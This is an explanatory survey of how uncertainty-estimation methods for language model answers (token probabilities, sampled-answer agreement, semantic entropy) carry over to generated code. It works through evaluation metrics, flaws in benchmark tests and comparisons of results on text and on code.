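# How well uncertainty methods built for natural language work on code written by language models

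## Uncertainty scores and how they are tested on text and on code

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Uncertainty estimation is the study of scores that help tell the two apart. Researchers developed most of these scores for natural language, on tasks such as answering questions and summarising articles. Language models now also write a great deal of code, and faulty code can run without an error message and cause damage later. Since about 2022, researchers have been applying the same scores to code, with mixed results.

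The task looks the same for text and code. A model answers a prompt, and a rule called an uncertainty estimator gives the answer a score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Many papers instead use a confidence score between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be correct. The estimator can't use the reference answer. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem for code so that the estimator also can't use the tests that decide whether the program is correct. Some estimators do run the program on made-up inputs, but they still lack the correct outputs to compare against. A developer could use a good score to choose which programs to check first, or a system could use it to decide when to withhold an answer.

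### Three families of estimator

At each step, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Token-probability methods turn the probabilities of the tokens in the answer into one number, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. These methods need only one answer and almost no extra computing, but companies often restrict access to the probabilities. Huang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, could obtain only the five most likely tokens at each position from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, noted that OpenAI's latest models at the time did not return token probabilities.

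Sampling-based methods give the model the same prompt several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and measure how far the answers agree. They assume that the answers will vary more when the model is uncertain. Most of these methods need only the text of the answers, so they work on closed commercial models, but they take several times as much computation as generating one answer. Huang and colleagues drew five answers per prompt, and Bouchard and colleagues drew ten in addition to the original. The methods also need an equivalence check or a similarity measure, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. Semantic entropy, the best-known method of this kind, groups the answers by meaning, using a model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, and then measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

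Self-assessment methods prompt the model to judge its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced one version, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and an instruction to judge whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". This requires one extra query and access to one token's probability. Verbalised confidence doesn't require access to token probabilities, because the model writes its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain".

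*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also catalogues Bayesian and ensemble methods, most of which vary the model's weights or train several models. Nearly all of these methods require access to the weights, many require further training, and research on code makes little use of them.

Most methods in the three families were developed on fairly short texts. TriviaQA, a standard test set, contains factual questions with answers of a few words. CNN/Daily Mail, a standard set for summarisation, pairs news articles with summaries assembled from their highlights. To test an estimator on such data, a researcher first has to decide which answers are correct, and this takes judgement when the answers are free text. The usual options are to count the words that the answer shares with a reference text (the ROUGE scores), to compare the two texts as vectors, or to ask another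 language model whether the answer is correct. The first two give a degree of similarity, so the researcher must also pick a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight estimators on question answering and found that their ranking changed across seven ways of labelling the answers. One cause was answer length. A common ROUGE score favours short answers, and the probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so the label and the estimator tend to agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Answer length alone was a competitive estimator under word-overlap and vector-based labels, but it came last when a language model did the labelling. Labelling by a language model also agreed best with human judges on 450 sampled answers.

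### Ranking and calibration

The most common measure of an estimator is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but a count of pairs gives the same number. Write $s$ for the confidence score; then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid i \text{ correct}, j \text{ wrong}).$$

Suppose a model gives three correct answers, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. These form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counted as half, so here it is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it.

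Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A score is calibrated if, among answers with a confidence near 0.7, about 70% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

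Suppose the example's scores are split into two bins, one below 0.5 and one above it. The low bin holds 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.5. The high bin holds the other three scores, with a mean of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.67. The ECE is 2/5 × 0.2 + 3/5 × 0.067 = 0.12. The result depends heavily on where the bins fall when there are only five answers, and somewhat even in real evaluations.

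The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In the example it is 0.172. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 for every answer gives 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and ranking, so it is convenient as a single figure but sometimes misleading.

A score can be well calibrated but poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, an estimator that returns 0.6 every time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Something close to this happened in tests by Bouchard and colleagues, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems with one program per problem (a pass@1 of 0.91). The table gives their results for three confidence scores on that model. The last row is a calculation for a constant score of 0.91.

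| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole program, adjusted for length | 0.580 | 0.015 | 0.078 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.767 |
| Functional entropy (a language model groups sampled programs by behaviour) | 0.829 | 0.152 | 0.104 |
| Constant 0.91 | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.082 |

Of the three estimators, the length-adjusted probability has the best ECE and Brier score, but it is barely better than the constant and nearly useless for finding the 9% of programs that are wrong. The lowest token probability is much better at finding them, though its values are very poor estimates of the probability that a program is correct. Developers can often correct such estimates by fitting a new scale to labelled examples (recalibration). A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't fix a bad ranking.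 This is a good reason to treat AUROC as the main measure and to interpret ECE alongside the model's accuracy.

### What changes when the answer is a program

The first difference between testing on text and testing on code is the correctness label. A program is functionally correct if it does what the task asks, and in practice researchers count it as correct if it passes every test in a set. They don't compare it with a reference text, so a program that looks nothing like the reference solution can still be correct. This avoids the length bias that Santilli and colleagues found, since being short does not in itself help a program pass tests.

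Programs are also longer than the answers used to develop these methods. Sharma and David report around 200 tokens for each program in their experiments, whereas the question-answering data behind the original methods typically had one-word answers. A method that multiplies or averages token probabilities therefore uses far more tokens on code, and many of them (brackets, indentation, repeated variable names) have little to do with whether the program is correct.

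Wording and meaning are also related differently in code than in text. One of Sharma and David's examples asks for a function that counts passengers over 60, where each passenger is a 15-character string whose twelfth and thirteenth characters give the age. Three programs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct use different variable names and forms of loop, but all read the age from the right place, so they are equivalent to the user. Three programs from an older model, Salesforce's codegen-6B-mono, look almost identical, but all are wrong because they read part of the phone number instead of the age. One reads the first three characters of the string, another the second to fourth, and the third the sixth and seventh. A reader judging by appearance would see more agreement in the second set than in the first.

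Two programs can look nearly identical to a similarity measure and still do different things because of a single character. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares a function that finds the largest number in a list with one that finds the smallest. The two share their loop, set-up and nearly all their text, and the important difference is a > in place of a <. Both a word-overlap measure and CodeBERT, a model that represents code as vectors, rated them as nearly identical. Small changes can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, such as adding "not", so code differs from natural language here only in degree. But a sentence with one wrong word is often still roughly right, which is usually not true of a program with one wrong index.

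Code has an advantage over text here because equivalence can be defined exactly. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. No general procedure can decide this for all programs, but researchers can approximate it. There is no exact definition of when two summaries of a news article mean the same thing.

### The benchmarks and their tests

Most of the evidence on code comes from six sets of problems:

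- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems from OpenAI, each with a function signature, a short description and unit tests.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has 974 introductory tasks from crowd workers, by the count in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026).
- MultiPL-E translates existing problems into other programming languages; its Java version has 386 problems from MBPP.
- LiveCodeBench collects Python problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with 831 problems in the version that Sharma and David used and 1,055 in the version that Bouchard and colleagues used.
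- LiveSQLBench has 270 tasks that ask for a database query in the language SQL, and a query counts as correct if its output matches that of a reference query.
- BigCodeBench has Python tasks that involve calls to external software libraries; Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, use it alongside HumanEval.

Code that passes its tests may be labelled correct even though it contains errors the tests miss. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, count an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval and three in MBPP. They also took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode's judging system, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. On *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, the measured performance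 of every model fell as the number of tests grew, including that of strong reasoning models of the time such as o4-mini. In LiveSQLBench, a wrong query can also pass if it happens to return the right rows from the database used for testing.

More tests help only up to a point. Tests written in the same way tend to catch the same errors, so a new one adds less than an independent test would. Ma and colleagues give an approximate ceiling on the chance of catching a faulty program with any number of such tests:

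$$1 - (1 - p)^{1/\rho},$$

where $p$ is the average chance that one test exposes the fault and $\rho$ is the average correlation between tests. With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, an unlimited supply of tests is worth about five independent ones, and the chance of detection stops at about 83%.

Correct programs can also be labeled buggy, and buggy ones labeled correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) audits an earlier collection of correct and buggy programs built on these benchmarks. Of the 164 HumanEval programs labeled correct, 17 failed a stronger set of tests, while four programs labeled buggy met their written requirements. The collection's checking step had never run the MBPP tests, so it accepted 252 buggy programs.

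Wrong programs that pass the tests can lower an estimator's measured AUROC. Suppose that the true AUROC is 0.85 and that a fifth of the programs that pass are wrong. If the estimator scores those programs like any other wrong program, it has an even chance of ranking one of them above a failing program, and the measured AUROC is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78. If two fifths are wrong, it is 0.71. This is the milder case in the analysis by Santilli and colleagues, in which label errors are unrelated to the score and move every estimator's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any estimator.

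Labelling errors are worse when they correlate with the uncertainty score, and code probably has some errors of this kind. Wrong programs that pass a thin test suite are likely to be nearly right, and they may well receive the same high confidence as correct programs. The measured AUROC is then higher than the true one. A result from Huang and colleagues points this way. They found that estimators were better at separating correct programs from programs that do not run than from programs that run but give wrong results. The best AUROC per model was higher in the first case by 0.095 on average. The errors that tests are most likely to miss may therefore also be the ones that estimators are worst at finding. If so, published figures for code could be somewhat too high, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

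### The studies from 2022 to 2026

Early research on these scores included code, but not as its main subject. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on HumanEval along with other tasks. They also trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When the model was trained only on trivia questions, this ability carried over partly to code, with an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.687 on Python problems. Training on a mixture that included Python problems raised the AUROC on Python problems to 0.881.

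In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested twelve estimators on four text tasks and two code benchmarks, and they later extended the study to models as recent as GPT-4o. Methods that compare several samples did best overall in both domains. Token-probability methods did relatively better on code, where they came first in 3 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 1 of 32 on text. The researchers reported correlations with a similarity score for text but AUROC for code. These measures cannot be converted into each other, so the results do not show whether errors are harder to detect in code than in text.

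In 2025, Sharma and David tested whether semantic entropy works on code by running it in its original form on LiveCodeBench. They found no significant relation between the score and the share of tests passed; on easy problems with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the correlation was −0.04. That correlation became −0.56 when they changed how the method decides which programs are the same and left the rest nearly unchanged.

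Most of the other direct evidence dates from 2026. Bouchard and colleagues compared all three families on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, using five OpenAI and Google models from 2024 and 2025. Ren and colleagues based a score on how sampled programs behave when run. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, replaced the single score with a partial program and guaranteed, with high confidence, that at least one way of completing it is correct. Rakasi and colleagues tested five methods on models of roughly one to three billion parameters and found mostly weak correlations with correctness. The only strong method in their comparison, which they call P(True), is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests. It relies on test results, which an uncertainty estimator is supposed to do without, and has little in common with the P(True)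 of Kadavath and colleagues.

Ou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of text and code, since they applied the same estimators to the same models on both. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, a score based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on HumanEval. A score that counts the distinct meanings among sampled answers fell further, from 0.70 to 0.55. HumanEval is small and each of its figures has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the first drop could be partly noise, but noise is less likely to explain the second.

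Two estimators that performed equally well on trivia thus performed differently on code. One part of an estimator produces the answers, another extracts something from them (probabilities, or a verdict on which answers match), and a third turns that into a number. The entropy formula is the same whether the groups of matching answers contain sentences or programs, but the model that forms the groups was trained on sentences. Judging whether an estimator can work on code therefore means identifying which part depends on the output being natural language and checking whether the rest still works once that part is replaced.

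## Token probabilities: what carries over and what is lost

Token-probability methods are the easiest to move from text to code, because a model assigns a probability to each bracket and variable name in a program just as it does to each word in a sentence, and the same formulas work on both. It is difficult to turn a long list of probabilities into one number. On code, scores built from the few least certain tokens usually beat scores that average over the whole program, and this is also true for some kinds of text. No score works well for every model.

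### Six scores from the same probabilities

Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens, and the model gave the $j$-th token a probability of $p_j$. The probability of the whole answer (the joint probability) is the product of all the $p_j$. Length-normalised sequence probability takes the $L$-th root of this product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\text{LNSP} = \Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Bigr)^{1/L}.$$

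Many papers on text use perplexity instead. Perplexity is 1 divided by LNSP, so the two have the same AUROC once the sign is reversed. Minimum token probability keeps only the weakest token:

$$\text{MTP} = \min_j \, p_j.$$

These two scores look only at the token that the model actually wrote. The others also look at the alternatives. Let $p_{j,1}$ be the probability of the most likely token at position $j$, $p_{j,2}$ that of the second most likely, and so on. Probability margin is the average gap between the top two:

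$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} (p_{j,1} - p_{j,2}).$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the alternatives, and negentropy turns it into a confidence score. For each position, the method takes the $K$ most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1 (call the results $q_{j,k}$) and computes

$$\text{TN}_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{j,k}\log q_{j,k}.$$

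Token negentropy, $\text{TN}_j$, is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all $K$ tokens are equally likely. Average token negentropy is the mean of $\text{TN}_j$ over the answer, and minimum token negentropy is the lowest $\text{TN}_j$ in the answer.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) proposes a compromise between the average and the extreme. It computes the entropy $H_j$ at each position over the model's whole vocabulary and averages the $M$ highest values:

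$$U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H_{(i)}, \qquad H_{(1)} \ge H_{(2)} \ge \dots$$

The paper calls this top-K entropy and sets K to 5. Its K is the number of positions in the program, not the number of alternatives at one position, hence the separate letter $M$. This is an uncertainty score, so higher values mean the program is more likely to be wrong.

These scores can give conflicting results even for a single token. Suppose the model picks a token with probability 0.5. In the first case, one other token has the remaining 0.5, and in the second, four other tokens have 0.125 each. The token probability is the same in both cases. The margin is 0 in the first case and 0.375 in the second, so the first is less certain by this measure. Negentropy with $K = 5$ is 0.57 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, which makes the second less certain.

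The scores also differ in how much access to the model they need. The first two need only the probability of each chosen token, while the others need the probabilities of alternative tokens. *DECK* (2026) could get token probabilities through the APIs for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### How a long program hides a weak token

Suppose a model writes a program of 200 tokens, about the length that Sharma and David report. It gives 199 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 and one token, perhaps a comparison operator, a probability of 0.30. For the entropy calculation, each 0.99 token has one alternative, at 0.01, and the 0.30 token has four, at 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10. The table compares this program with one in which all 200 tokens have a probability of 0.99.

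| Score | All tokens at 0.99 | One token at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.134 | 0.041 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| Probability margin | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| Average token negentropy ($K = 5$) | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Minimum token negentropy ($K = 5$) | 0.965 | 0.053 |
| Mean of the five highest entropies | 0.056 | 0.350 |

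The three averages barely change. A drop from 0.990 to 0.984 would be enough to pick out the program with the weak token only if the other tokens' probabilities didn't vary between programs, but they do. A correct program whose tokens all have probability 0.98, perhaps because its variable names are slightly unusual, has an LNSP of 0.980 and ranks below the program with the weak token. The two minimum scores and the mean of the five highest entropies would all rank the correct program higher.

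Averaging hides a single low-probability token less in a short answer than in a long one. In a five-token answer with four tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.30, LNSP is 0.78. A score developed on trivia questions could therefore look sensitive to one such token but lose most of that sensitivity on code.

The weak token cuts the joint probability by 70% however long the program is, but length lowers it too. Adding about 119 tokens at 0.99 has the same effect as the one weak token, so a long correct program can easily rank below a short wrong one. The joint probability of a very long program can also be too small for a computer to store, a problem called underflow. At an average of 0.9 per token, the joint probability of 1,000 tokens is about $10^{-46}$, which single precision rounds to zero, so all programs that long would tie. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities avoids underflow,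 but the result still depends on length.

Dividing by length may not be the right choice, even on text. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared the two forms on three question-answering sets with five open models. The log-probability of the whole answer had an average AUROC of 0.715, against 0.646 for the version averaged over tokens, and did better in 12 of the 15 settings. However, they labelled the answers with a ROUGE score, so the length bias that Santilli and colleagues found may have helped the unnormalised version. Labelling code with tests avoids this bias, but length could still be informative if harder problems need longer programs. Bouchard and colleagues report only the normalised form for code.

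### Results on Python

Bouchard and colleagues computed five of these scores for the Python problems in LiveCodeBench. For each problem, they scored the one program that each model wrote by always choosing its most likely token. The table gives the AUROC for each model, and the last row gives the share of problems that the model solved.

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
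|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.691 | 0.761 | 0.729 | 0.757 |
| Probability margin | 0.554 | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.752 |
| Average token negentropy | 0.582 | 0.695 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.776 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.738 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.797 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Pass@1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

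Minimum token negentropy is the most dependable of the five, at 0.77 to 0.80 for every model. Across the study's three languages, it is the best token-probability score in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The best sampling-based scores reached 0.83 to 0.87 on the same Python problems, but they require generating ten more programs per problem.

The case for minimum scores is weaker than this ranking suggests. Minimum negentropy beats average negentropy by 0.19 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.07 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by less than 0.01 on the two GPT models. Minimum token probability is the worst of the five scores on both GPT models. The large gains are on the two models that solve most of the problems. Perhaps a weaker model is less certain throughout a program it gets wrong, and an average reflects this, while a stronger model's mistakes are confined to a few tokens. The results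 can't separate a model's ability from other differences in how the companies build their models, because they cover only five models from two companies.

Nearly every program of this length, whether correct or wrong, also seems to contain at least one unlikely token. Bouchard and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.824 for minimum token probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since 91% of the programs were correct, this implies that the least likely token in each program had an average probability of only about 0.09. The score still works because the least likely tokens in wrong programs tend to have even lower probabilities.

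*Code Is More Than Text* tests this more directly by comparing the average entropy, the highest entropy and the mean of the five highest on the same programs. It uses five open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and four Python benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP and two parts of APPS, a collection of coding competition problems. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | Mean of five highest |
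|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.483 | 0.542 | 0.588 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.673 |

The mean of the five highest token entropies beats the mean over all tokens in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, which is strong evidence that averaging over a whole program loses information. But the single highest entropy is hardly better than the overall mean for most of these models. The paper's explanation is that one spike may be noise, such as uncertainty about formatting, whereas five are less likely to be. It found that AUROC rises as the number of tokens averaged goes from one to five and then levels off.

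Results differ as much between models as between scores. On Qwen3-14B, the mean of the five highest entropies matches the best method in the comparison that samples several programs, and takes 2.3 seconds per HumanEval problem instead of 7.1. On Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, it trails the best such method by about 0.10. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are from the same family and solve a similar share of the problems, so a developer couldn't have predicted this difference from the model's name or pass rate. Developers need to test a token-probability score on their own model before relying on it.

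Another way to get more out of token probabilities is to sample several programs and average their length-normalised probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues found that this beat the probability of a single program on all five models in Python, with a rise from 0.729 to 0.821 for GPT-4o. Random samples show the model's confidence in other programs it might have written, as well as in the one it writes by always taking the likeliest token. However, sampling gives up the main advantage of token-probability methods, which is that they need only one answer.

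The other is to train a small classifier to combine several scores. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) did this for text and code with four of the same models. It found that combining single-answer token scores helped only a little, while combining sampling-based scores did nearly as well as combining all the scores. The token scores probably repeat much of the same information, since they are all computed from the same probabilities.

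### The same score on text and on code

*OpenHalDet* (2026) tested perplexity, which is in effect LNSP, on many tasks with the same model, Qwen3-8B. The AUROC averaged 0.67 over eight question-answering sets and 0.58 over two code sets. Ou and colleagues also found a drop from TriviaQA to HumanEval, but the *OpenHalDet* scores varied widely within both text and code. On text, the AUROC was 0.76 for TriviaQA, 0.55 for XSum (a summarisation set) and 0.53 for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On code, it was 0.65 for HumanEval, higher than for XSum or HotpotQA, and 0.51 for MBPP. The best result, 0.79, was on a set of tool calls, which are also written in a formal syntax but are usually much shorter than programs. How well token probabilities work therefore depends on the particular task, not just on whether the output is text or code.

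Token probabilities consistently do poorly at predicting whether programs for MBPP tasks are correct. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the average log-probability had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.46 on MBPP for four open code models, which is worse than guessing. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the mean entropy scored 0.53 to 0.59, and the mean of the five highest entropies only 0.57 to 0.62. A plausible reason is that MBPP's task descriptions are short and leave details open, rather than that the programming is difficult, since the tasks are introductory. A model may assign high probability to a program that fits one reading of the task but fails because the tests assume another. Token probabilities measure how sure the model is of the next token given everything before it, including its own interpretation of the task, so they don't directly measure doubt about that interpretation once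 the model has committed to it.

### Comments and code

Programs often contain natural-language comments, which don't affect what the program does. *Code Is More Than Text* asked its models for brief comments and then computed the mean of the five highest token entropies separately for code and comments. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.716 for code tokens, 0.375 for comment tokens and 0.728 for all tokens.

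Comment tokens are probably uninformative because a model can split its probability between wordings such as "count the older passengers" and "tally passengers over 60" even when it has little uncertainty about what its next loop should do. Huang and colleagues describe this as a general problem with token entropy, which reflects both the number of ways to phrase the same content and the model's uncertainty about that content. In a comment, nearly all the entropy could come from phrasing. The researchers suggest that single-answer scores may have done relatively better on code in their study because programming languages allow less freedom of phrasing.

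The AUROC of 0.375 is clearly below the roughly 0.5 that uninformative comments would give, so correct programs tended to have the more uncertain comments. The paper doesn't test why. The model may comment more on problems it can solve. The five highest entropies in a long set of comments will usually be higher than those in a short set, so this would make correct programs look more uncertain. The result would then depend more on when the model writes comments than on what its uncertainty means.

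The paper recommends keeping the comments when scoring. The score for all tokens is 0.012 higher than the score for code alone, but such a small difference on one model doesn't settle the matter. It does suggest that comment tokens seldom dominate the five highest entropies, because they would probably lower the combined score if they did.

### Unlikely tokens that are not mistakes

Code can also be written in several valid ways, which can lower token probabilities. A model may split probability between a `for` loop and a `while` loop, or between `total` and `result` as a name, when either would work. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out that when a score is based on the lowest token probabilities, a low value may reflect several valid continuations or a correct token that was rare in the training data. The paper proposes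 weighting each token by how much attention the model gives it while writing the rest of the code, on the theory that a doubtful token matters more if later tokens depend on it.

The position of a token also matters. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that models have the most trouble predicting the start of a new line, where they choose what the program does next. The method measures either the entropy or the gap in probability between the top two tokens at the first token after the indentation. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the model reasons in words before it writes the line. This raised the share of problems solved by up to 6.1% on MHPP, a set of 210 hard Python problems. Uncertainty at the start of a line is therefore useful for deciding when to reason longer, but this result does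 not establish that it also identifies wrong programs after they are finished, since a model may hesitate between two approaches that both work.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trained classifiers to predict correctness from the model's internal states. One version kept only the states at high-entropy tokens, to try to pick out the important ones. The paper concluded that high entropy alone doesn't reliably mark the positions that decide whether a program is correct.

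*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against local scores. It looked at the least confident 10% of tokens in each program. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, confidence in these tokens was higher in correct programs than in wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. On MBPP+, the corresponding version of MBPP, the difference was weak for several models and not statistically significant for one. On BigCodeBench, confidence in these tokens was substantially higher in wrong programs for two models.

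Part of this could be dilution again. In the example of 200 tokens, the weakest 10% is the one token at 0.30 and 19 at 0.99, with a mean of 0.96, so most of the signal is gone. The stricter tests may matter too, because they also catch nearly correct programs, which are probably the hardest to detect from a score. Neither dilution nor stricter tests explain the reversal on BigCodeBench. Perhaps a correct call to an external library often contains names that the model has seldom seen, while a wrong program uses familiar code. Minimum scores did well enough on LiveCodeBench that this result isn't enough to reject them, but it shows that their advantage depends on the kind of programming task.

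### Whether the weakest token also wins on text

*Code Is More Than Text* attributes its score's success to "token fragility", meaning that one wrong token can break a program but rarely ruins a sentence. If this were the whole explanation, minimum scores should have no advantage on text.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum token probability with perplexity on four question-answering sets, using open models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The minimum did better in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, the AUROC was 0.75 for the minimum and 0.39 for perplexity. Perplexity did better in the other two combinations, both on TriviaQA, by less than 0.02. TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, so averaging over their tokens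 does little to hide a single low probability.

Their reasoning is nearly the same as the argument made for code. A wrong name or date takes up only a few tokens in an otherwise confident answer, so averaging over all the tokens hides it. They also found the single minimum too sensitive, because it can be low for rare but correct words and for words that the model splits into odd pieces. Their own score averages the confidence of each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest average. It did better than the plain minimum in most of the settings, and it is a similar compromise to averaging the five highest entropies.

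The minimum token probability isn't the best measure for all text, however. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), it did very well on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The older results from Huang and colleagues point to a clearer difference between text and code. Four of their twelve estimators need only one answer: the highest and the average negative log-probability, and the highest and the average entropy. The other eight compare several answers, obtained either by sampling or by replacing one token and letting the model continue. Of the two log-probability scores, the average did better than the highest in 25 of 32 combinations of model and task on text, while the highest did better in 9 of 14 on code.

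This reversal deserves some caution because many of the correlations on text were close to zero, so in a good number of those 32 cases neither score was useful and it matters little which did better. On text, the extreme score was also an average of the extremes within each sentence, which softens it. The best result on code, an AUROC of 0.91 for GPT-4o mini on HumanEval, comes from 40 problems with only a handful of wrong programs.

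Still, the direction makes sense. Three of the four text tasks were summarisation, translation and long explanatory answers, and the researchers graded all four by how similar the output was to a reference text. One bad word lowers such a grade only slightly, so averaging over all tokens is reasonable. A short factual answer is right or wrong as a whole, often because of one name. A program that has to pass every test is also right or wrong as a whole, though it is as long as a summary. The best way to combine token probabilities therefore seems to depend less on whether the output is code than on how much of it has to be wrong before the whole answer counts as wrong. The GSM8K results don't fit this well, since those answers are also either right or wrong, so it is at best a rule of thumb for choosing which score to try first.

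## Why grouping answers with a text-entailment model fails on programs

Token-probability scores mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer. To reduce the effect of wording, semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. This works well on short text answers. On programs, the grouping step usually puts every sample in the same group, so the method gives full confidence whether the code is right or wrong.

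### Semantic entropy on short answers

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method for question answering. It checks equivalence with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Two answers count as the same if the label is entailment in both directions. Both directions are needed because "He was born in May 1950" entails "He was born in 1950", but the reverse doesn't hold. The researchers used DeBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. They put the question in front of each answer because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim.

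The first answer starts a group. The method compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, adds it to a group if the check succeeds, and otherwise starts a new group. The probability of a group $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

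Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. The NLI model classifies the first two as entailing each other, so they form one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", all three answers would stay separate and the entropy would remain 0.94.

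Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version of semantic entropy for models whose token probabilities aren't available. It replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of sampled answers in the group, and they found it performed about as well.

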